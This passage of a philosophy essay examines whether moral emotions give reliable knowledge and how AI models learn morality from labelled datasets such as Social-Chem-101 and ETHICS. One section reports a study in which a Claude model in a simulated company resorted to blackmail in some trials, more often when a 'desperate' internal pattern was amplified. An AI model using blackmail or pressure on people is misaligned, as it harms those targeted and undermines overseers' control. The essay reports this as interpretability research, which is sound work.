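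Greene largely agrees about how such learning works, and now thinks that learning, more than an innate reaction to violence, explains the usual response to the footbridge case. But he points out that such feelings attach directly to actions, without any record of what made the action good or bad. In some experiments, a rat that has learned to press a lever for food keeps pressing it after eating its fill, because the lever itself still attracts the rat. Greene thinks that aversion to the push is similar. In ordinary life, violent acts like shoving people off bridges do harm and save nobody, so we learn to feel bad about them, and we still feel bad in a hypothetical case where the shove saves five lives.

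This is a plausible account of how the aversion could mislead us, but it assumes that shoving people is ordinarily wrong only because of its results. If shoving someone is also wrong because it treats the victim as an object to use, the reason for the aversion still applies in the footbridge case.

### What tells us that a moral feeling was mistaken?

Greene says that learning produces good intuitions only if a person encounters a representative range of cases and receives feedback that matches the values she wants to live by. The nurse has both, because she sees whether her patients recover. Nina is angry that James told a nurse about her private life, and it is less clear what could give her such feedback. She might discover that he never told anyone, which would show that her anger was unfitting, but only by correcting a factual belief. A fever can reveal an infection, but if Nina already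 has the facts right, no later event will similarly reveal whether James wronged her.

She can still learn that a friend thinks she is overreacting, that James is sorry, or that she feels differently a month later. But these are further moral responses, which could be mistaken too, and Hutcheson offered no better remedy for a faulty moral sense. Seeing how her anger affects James may help, but his distress will count against her anger only if she already thinks his distress matters.

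Social feedback can also make feelings less reliable. A boy whose neighbours despise gay couples wins their approval whenever he shares their contempt. His capacity to learn may be working perfectly, and the better it works, the more prejudiced he becomes. Railton accepts that responses learned from biased experience will be biased.

The lack of independent feedback is a serious problem, and it extends beyond feelings. A utilitarian never learns from experience that only consequences matter, and an intellectualist never learns from experience that the principles that seem true to her are correct. Reasoning can help them both find inconsistencies, as it can help Nina, but it doesn't give them feedback equivalent to the patient's recovery.

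How serious the problem is depends on what moral facts are. If acts are right or wrong regardless of what anyone feels, other people's reactions are at best indirect evidence, and realists have to explain why evolution and upbringing would have given us feelings that match the facts. Berker describes Sharon Street's argument that all our value judgments would be unjustified if certain forms of realism were true, because judgments need not be accurate to help people reproduce. Berker does not find the argument convincing.

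If an act's wrongness instead depends on what people would disapprove of from the common point of view, their reactions are more like the feedback a comedian gets from laughter. If Nina tells several people with no stake in the matter what happened, and none of them disapproves of what James did, she has learned something about whether it was wrong. But if she consults only people who share her prejudices, their reactions may mislead her, just as a comedian who performs only for friends may think he is funnier than he is.

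Prinz's relativism makes moral feelings easier to check, but largely by reducing the ways they can be mistaken. On his view, a person can discover that a hangover caused her anger at a colleague, but not that her settled contempt for a group of people is mistaken.

### A reliable habit with unreliable emotions

Hutton (2025), in *Unreliable emotions and ethical knowledge*, tries to show that emotions can provide moral knowledge even if they are often wrong. His argument needs only the assumption that some emotions fit their targets and others don't, which realists and many of their opponents can accept. It runs as follows:

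1. A habit of forming beliefs can produce knowledge only if it is reliable, meaning that enough of the beliefs are true.
2. Our emotions are often unfitting, because we grew up in flawed societies and because moods and other irrelevant influences affect us.
3. So if we believed everything our emotions presented to us, our habit would be unreliable.
4. But certain signs accompany unfitting emotions more often than fitting ones.
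5. A person who notices these signs, and suspends belief when they are present, avoids more false beliefs than true ones, in proportion.
6. If she avoids enough of the false ones, her habit is reliable, although her emotions are no better than before.

Hutton compares this with eyesight. Two women have equally poor night vision. They see well by day, but half of what they seem to see at night is wrong. One always believes her eyes, and 74.5% of her beliefs are right. The other suspends judgment at night, and 99% of her beliefs are right.

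Here is an example with invented numbers. A woman has 100 moral emotions, of which 60 are fitting. She notices a warning sign in 40 cases and forms no belief in them:

| | Fitting | Unfitting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions she has | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Emotions she sets aside | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Beliefs she forms | 50 (true) | 10 (false) | 60 |

Of the 60 beliefs she forms, 50 are true, or about 83%, compared with 60% if she had trusted every emotion. The drawback is that she has no opinion about 40 cases, including ten in which trusting her emotion would have given her a true belief. Caution alone would not have made her more accurate. If she had set aside half of the fitting emotions and half of the unfitting ones, she would have formed 30 true beliefs and 20 false ones, which is still 60%.

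Hutton does not set a threshold for knowledge, so it remains open whether 83% is enough. The woman would have to catch 38 of her 40 unfitting emotions to reach 95% without giving up any more true beliefs.

Hutton thinks ordinary people can do about as well as that because they can draw on several kinds of sign. Nina might feel embarrassed about her anger, or have a nagging doubt about whether James did anything wrong. She might notice that a neighbour's lawnmower has made her irritable all morning. Her anger might clash with her belief that another friend did nothing wrong by doing the same thing. Or she might see a listener's face fall as she tells the story.

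In Hutton's model, 80% of a woman's emotions are fitting, and treating embarrassment as a warning raises the accuracy of her beliefs to 95%. He stresses that her embarrassment is no more reliable than her other emotions, since one in five instances of it is misplaced. But in the model, she is embarrassed about 160 of every 200 unfitting emotions. If she were embarrassed a quarter as often, with the same accuracy, only about 83% of her beliefs would be true. The result therefore depends heavily on how many of our unfitting emotions embarrass us, and Hutton has no data on that.

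More signs help only if they reveal different mistakes. Hutton calculates that if two people each have an independent 95% chance of noticing something wrong with an unfitting emotion, at least one will notice 99.75% of the time. Two people with the same upbringing are unlikely to be independent in this way, because they will probably notice each other's bad moods but not the prejudices they share.

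### Learning the signs

Nina can learn to trust some signs without already knowing which of her emotions were unfitting. Suppose she often reads colleagues' emails as insulting when she has slept badly, and later finds out that they meant to be friendly. She has learned from plain facts about their intentions that tiredness makes her quick to take offence, so she can be more careful about her anger at James when she is tired.

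She can also detect inconsistency without knowing the right answer. If she condemns the push but accepts the trapdoor, and can't find a difference that she thinks matters, at least one of her reactions is mistaken. Greene's experiments could therefore supply warning signs of the kind Hutton wants, but she could not learn from them which reaction to give up. Judith Jarvis Thomson, who named the trolley problem, eventually responded to the contrast between the switch and the footbridge by concluding that a bystander may not turn the trolley either.

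Other signs do depend on moral beliefs, and Hutton suggests that these beliefs could come from earlier emotions. A person's first moral beliefs might be only moderately accurate but still help her set aside some unfitting emotions. Her next beliefs would then be more accurate and a better check on later emotions. This is circular, but Hutton argues that the circle is virtuous as long as the person's beliefs clash more often with unfitting emotions than with fitting ones. She can gain knowledge this way without first proving that they do. But to find out whether the method works for her, she can rely only on her own and other people's moral responses.

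Hutton accepts that the method will fail for people whose feelings are badly distorted. He also concedes that if utilitarianism were true, everyone's moral emotions would probably be too misleading for these checks to correct. So he cannot use the method to refute Singer, but Singer would also have to establish utilitarianism without assuming that the emotions opposed to it are unreliable.

The method can even lead someone to keep a false belief and dismiss a fitting emotion. Huckleberry Finn believes that he ought to turn Jim in, but his feelings for Jim conflict with that belief. If he had treated the conflict as a warning sign, he would have set aside the feelings and kept the belief.

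## AI systems trained on verdicts given without feeling

Huck could notice that his feelings conflicted with his belief about Jim. An AI system that learns from people's moral verdicts usually can't notice such a conflict, because it gets the verdicts without the feelings. Researchers train and test these systems on many short descriptions of conduct, each with a label such as "wrong" or "not wrong". If moral intuitions are emotions, it may matter whether the people who supplied the labels felt anything when they judged the conduct.

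### How researchers collected the labels

*Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020) describes the dataset Social-Chem-101, which is built on 104,000 one-sentence situations from two Reddit forums, a collection of everyday stories, and the headlines of an advice column. Paid online workers wrote 292,000 rules of thumb about these situations, such as "It is rude to run a blender at 5am". They were asked for the basics of good behaviour, as one might explain them to a five-year-old. A worker, usually not the one who had written the rule, then rated the action it described on a five-point scale from "very bad" to "very good". Workers had to record the judgment that the rule expressed, even if they disagreed with it, but they could signal disagreement by estimating that few people would accept the rule.

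The question closest to feelings was how much cultural pressure the workers, or people they knew, felt about the action. But someone can feel strong pressure to wear clothes in public without being angry at anyone. Only 137 people did all this work, which, if shared equally, would be about 2,100 rules on some 760 situations each. They could also skip situations they found disturbing, so the dataset may have gaps where feelings would have been strongest.

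Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) built ETHICS, the dataset presented in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, from over 130,000 examples about justice, virtue, duty, well-being and everyday morality. For everyday morality, workers wrote short scenarios in pairs, with the narrator doing something clearly wrong in one of them. Five other workers relabelled each scenario, and the researchers kept it only if at least four agreed. They added longer stories from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and other users vote on who was at fault, keeping only those with at least 100 votes and at least 95% agreement. Hendrycks and colleagues write that people usually judge acts by following "their intuitions and emotional responses", but they recorded only the verdicts.

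Neither team measured what the labellers felt about the cases, so we don't know how many of these verdicts people gave without feeling. Someone rating her thousandth rule probably felt little, while a Reddit user may have voted because the story made him furious.

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn about morality not only from such labels but also from huge amounts of ordinary text, much of it written by people who were angry, ashamed or grateful. Hendrycks and colleagues thought the ETHICS dataset was too small to teach a model ethics and meant it mainly as a test. But when researchers use labels to test whether a model judges well, any fault in the labels makes the test less reliable.

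### What an unfelt label is worth

Suppose Owen, a paid labeller, reads "I kicked my dog" and marks it "wrong" without feeling anything. Rationalists such as May would say that if Owen understood the sentence and reasoned well, his label is as good as that of someone who winced. Huemer could say the same if Owen simply grasped that the act was wrong.

Neo-sentimentalists can largely agree, since Owen can calmly believe that anger at the kick is fitting. They might object that his label doesn't record which feeling he had in mind. In Social-Chem-101, "bad" covers anything rude, unkind or frowned upon, so it doesn't show whether a labeller thought an act merited resentment or only mild annoyance.

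On Prinz's theory, Owen is not making a moral judgment when he clicks "wrong", but he may be reporting a stored sentiment. If so, his label predicts how he would react if he saw the kick. Nichols would say Owen is applying a rule that feelings helped to preserve. For Kauppinen, Owen either remembers that such acts are wrong or has at best an intuitive attraction to the verdict, which supports the verdict less than an intuition would.

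The label can be correct on all of these views. They differ more on cases for which Owen has no sentiment, rule or memory. Suppose a man trains a chatbot on his dead wife's messages and lets it keep writing to her mother, who has dementia. A rationalist expects Owen to work out what is wrong with this, if anything, by thinking about it. Kauppinen would expect him to do worse unless he feels something about the case. Without that feeling, he may borrow a verdict from a case that is only superficially similar, such as forging a letter.

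### An average that hides a failure

The following numbers are invented. Suppose unfelt labels match felt ones in 95% of familiar cases and 60% of novel ones, and 90% of cases are familiar. Out of 1,000 cases:

| Cases | Number | Matching labels | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 900 | 855 | 95% |
| Novel | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| All | 1,000 | 915 | 91.5% |

With only two possible labels, 60% agreement is little better than chance, but a researcher who saw only the overall figure would probably be satisfied. If half the cases were novel, overall agreement would fall to 77.5%.

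Discarding cases on which labellers disagree can make the problem harder to see. If the researcher dropped 90 of the 100 novel cases and agreement on the other ten stayed at 60%, overall agreement would rise to 94.6%. Hendrycks and colleagues reasonably discarded disputed cases because they wanted a test with clear answers, but a model's score on such a test is weak evidence of how it handles the cases they left out.

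Results from real language models show how much an average can hide, though they do not concern feelings. One model that Hendrycks and colleagues tested in 2020 correctly labelled 90.4% of a standard set of everyday-morality examples, but only 63.4% of a set of examples chosen because they were hard for other models. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, by Russo, Nozza and colleagues, compared newer models with people on 1,618 real dilemmas, with an average of 32 human judgments for each. The models reproduced human judgments only when people largely agreed. The study used rewritten versions of the dilemmas and kept only the 7.2% that a model never identified as coming from the Reddit forum, to reduce the risk that the models had memorised them.

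If labels given with feeling differed from those given without it, we still would not know which were right. A rationalist could look at the 40 novel cases in the table where the labels differ and conclude that feeling had misled people.

### Learning from other people's word

A model that learns from labels resembles a person who takes other people's word for what is right. In a 2009 article on moral testimony, the philosopher Alison Hills describes Eleanor, who has always enjoyed eating meat. A trustworthy friend tells her that it is wrong, and Eleanor believes it without further thought. Hills allows that Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong, but says she does not understand why. Someone who understood could explain the verdict in her own words and judge a similar case in which the reasons were different.

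A model could do better than Eleanor on this test, because it learns from thousands of verdicts and may pick up what they have in common. ETHICS partly checks for this with groups of claims that differ by a few words. In one group, a woman can reasonably expect her boyfriend to take her to dinner because it is their anniversary or her birthday, but not because his brother has died or she cheated on him. A model gets credit only if it labels every claim in a group correctly. In 2020, the best model did so for 60% of the ordinary groups about justice and 38% of the hard ones.

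Models can also give reasons for their verdicts, but a fluent explanation does not show that those reasons produced the verdict. The shoppers praised the knit of the tights they chose, even though the ones they had rejected were identical. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers on the ethical competence of language models and found that they focused mainly on whether models match human verdicts in carefully chosen scenarios. A model could pass such tests with no more understanding than Eleanor has.

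Testimony normally gives the hearer knowledge only if the speaker has it. Owen can know that kicking dogs is wrong long after the thought has stopped upsetting him, just as people remember the date of a battle after forgetting the lesson that taught it. But if he is guessing about the chatbot, a learner cannot gain knowledge from his guess. A worker who only records what someone else's rule dictates is not even vouching for the judgment.

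Other philosophers put more emphasis on the feelings that testimony fails to convey. Guy Fletcher argued in 2016 that relying on moral testimony seems odd because we expect moral judgments to come with moral sentiments, which are hard to acquire from testimony alone. Eleanor may sincerely believe her friend and still feel nothing when she sees a steak. In 2018, Laura Callahan proposed that moral understanding itself involves being emotionally and practically responsive to moral reasons, as well as having the intellectual abilities Hills lists.

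If Callahan is right, a model could pass every test of explanation and still lack moral understanding. Whether its verdicts would also be less accurate depends on what feelings do. If people use feelings to recognise new kinds of wrongdoing, a learner without them should misjudge more of these cases. If feelings only help people respond properly to wrongs they have already recognised, the learner's verdicts could all be true, and the lack would show in its conduct, as it does in psychopaths who can pick out moral offences but commit them anyway. Hills's tests are therefore useful for checking a model's judgment, whoever is right about understanding, but they don't show whether the model will act on what it can explain.

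### When the narrator has a feeling

In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, Saim and Jiang (2026) tested how mentioning an emotion changes models' moral ratings. They took 4,678 situations from Social-Chem-101 on which people were likely to disagree. GPT-5.1 then wrote two new versions of each, one with a positive emotion and one with a negative one. For example, the positive version of one situation was "Feeling joy, I am buying a purebred puppy", and the negative version began "Feeling remorse" instead. Seven models rated how acceptable each version was, from 1 to 7. Four people did the same for 100 of the situations, giving 1,200 human ratings in total.

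| Rater | Average change with a positive emotion | Average change with a negative emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | +1.21 | −1.15 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.92 | −0.52 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.79 | +0.12 |
| Qwen-3-30B | +0.64 | +0.15 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.47 | −0.45 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.12 | −0.24 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | −0.12 | −0.17 |
| Four people | +0.20 | +0.25 |

The two smallest models, with eight billion parameters each, reacted strongly, while GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Flash hardly reacted. Saim and Jiang also used 1,008 claims from the justice part of ETHICS. There, adding an emotion reversed a model's ranking of reasonable and unreasonable claims in 3% to 20% of the groups, depending on the model and the emotion. Remorse tended to make acts more acceptable and relief often made them less so, the opposite of what one might expect.

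Saim and Jiang conclude that people do not show the systematic shifts that models show, but their sample of four people is too small to establish this. The people's average ratings were 3.82 for the original situations, 4.02 with a positive emotion and 4.07 with a negative one. One person's ratings rose by 0.85 with a negative emotion, and without that person the average rise was about 0.04. Another person followed the pattern of the smaller models. All four, like many of the models, were more lenient towards a remorseful narrator. The results suggest that the smallest models react more strongly than people to emotion words, but they show no clear difference between people and the strongest models.

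It is also unclear whether a shift in the ratings is a mistake. Saim and Jiang wanted emotions unconnected with the act, but one of their templates begins with a phrase like "Out of anger", which gives the narrator's motive. Most people think it matters morally whether someone disowned his foster parents out of anger or out of fear. Saim and Jiang also say that the models rated each version independently, but they showed all three in one prompt and told the models to consider how much the emotion changed the act's acceptability. This may have made the models more likely to rate the versions differently.

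The experiment's main limitation for sentimentalism is that the emotion was the narrator's, whereas Anna's indignation is felt by the person judging. Saim and Jiang did not measure or change what their human raters felt, so the experiment cannot show whether emotionally engaged labellers would give different verdicts.

In an earlier study, *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) gave seven models 10,826 posts from the Reddit forum that Hendrycks and colleagues had used. The models disagreed widely with one another. Llama 2 blamed the person who wrote the post in 79% of cases, while Reddit users did so in 17%. GPT-4 came closest to the users' verdicts, with an agreement of 0.34 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. These results might suggest that models miss the feelings people respond to, but the models tested,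 which included GPT-4 and several small ones, are now old.

Sachdeva and van Nuenen also used a program to sort the explanations by theme. The models mentioned feelings less than any other theme, and less than Reddit users did. But the program classified what the explanations were about, not what anyone felt while writing them. Someone who is angry, for example, can write an explanation that mentions only fairness.

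One post was about a woman with social anxiety who asked her sibling to buy her an emergency contraceptive pill. The sibling refused because they wanted her to face her fear. The top comment called this "dangerously stupid" because the woman risked an unwanted pregnancy. Most of the models discussed anxiety and independence but overlooked the significance of the pill. Saim and Jiang cite the study as finding that models overlook emotional cues that people rely on. But this example is the only evidence for that, and Sachdeva and van Nuenen say further work must check how often it happens.

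### Emotion concepts inside a model

Researchers can also look for something like emotion in the model itself. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found patterns of internal activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic, that correspond to emotion concepts such as desperation and calm. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) suggests that such patterns may arise naturally because training pushes models to act like a character with human-like traits.

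The patterns influence what the model does. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) reports that the researchers identified 171 of them and could strengthen or weaken them. In a simulated company, the model used blackmail in 22% of trials. The rate rose to 72% when the researchers strengthened the "desperate" pattern and suppressed the "calm" one, and fell to zero when they did the opposite.

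Sofroniew and colleagues describe these as "functional emotions", without claiming that the model feels anything. Goldenberg and Gross object even to this term, arguing that human emotions have no consistent signature in the brain, so a consistent pattern for fear looks more like a learned concept than an emotion. But as with bodily patterns, variation between people does not show that one brain, or one model, lacks a stable pattern. A better reason for caution is that, as *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) notes, the patterns for the current speaker's emotions overlap with patterns researchers extracted from stories about other people. The model may be using the concept of desperation as a novelist does when she writes about a desperate character without being desperate herself.

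Goldenberg and Gross also point out that human fear narrows attention, speeds up decisions and lasts for a while. They say the model's patterns do nothing comparable, since its computation has a fixed structure. But even with a fixed structure, a language model weights earlier words differently depending on the text. Researchers could test whether a "desperate" pattern changes this weighting in a lasting way.

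The blackmail experiment concerned conduct, so it does not show that emotion concepts produce the model's moral verdicts. Researchers could test whether they do by doing to a model what Anna's imagined drug does to her. They would suppress the pattern for anger before the model read an unfamiliar case, then check whether its verdict changed while its description of the facts stayed the same. Such a change would show that the concept of anger influences the model's verdicts, but not that the act had seemed wrong to the model. The concept might have the same influence on a person who calmly works out who would be angry.

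### Should labellers feel something?

If feelings help people notice wrongs, researchers might ask labellers to imagine each case vividly before they judge it. But the labellers might then favour whoever they found easiest to imagine, as people on the virtual footbridge may have done. Collecting more labels would cancel out the effect of one person's bad mood, but not a prejudice that most labellers share. In Social-Chem-101, 89% of the workers were white and almost all had lived in the United States for at least ten years.

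In the invented example, felt and unfelt labels differ in 40 of the 100 novel cases. If the felt label is right in 30 of these, using felt labels instead of unfelt ones corrects 30 mistakes and introduces ten. If a shared prejudice means that the felt label is right in only ten, the switch corrects ten mistakes and introduces 30. Researchers cannot tell which is the case by counting the disagreements.

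So simply replacing detached labels with engaged ones would be a mistake. Researchers could instead collect both, from separate groups, for a sample of cases that over-represents novel and disputed ones. The engaged group would read an account of each case from the point of view of everyone affected, then report how the act struck them, what they felt and towards whom, and what they concluded. Where the groups disagreed, the researchers could check whether one group had missed a fact or sympathy had distorted the other's view. Rationalists have as much reason as sentimentalists to want these data, which would test their prediction that engaged labellers do no better than detached ones once both groups understand the facts equally well.

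The engaged group would have a harder job than Owen. Forbes and colleagues let workers skip situations about torture or abuse, but a detached labeler might miss the most in these cases. Researchers would have to pay people to read material that upsets them, and should limit how many such cases each person reads. A low limit would also help keep their feelings from wearing off.
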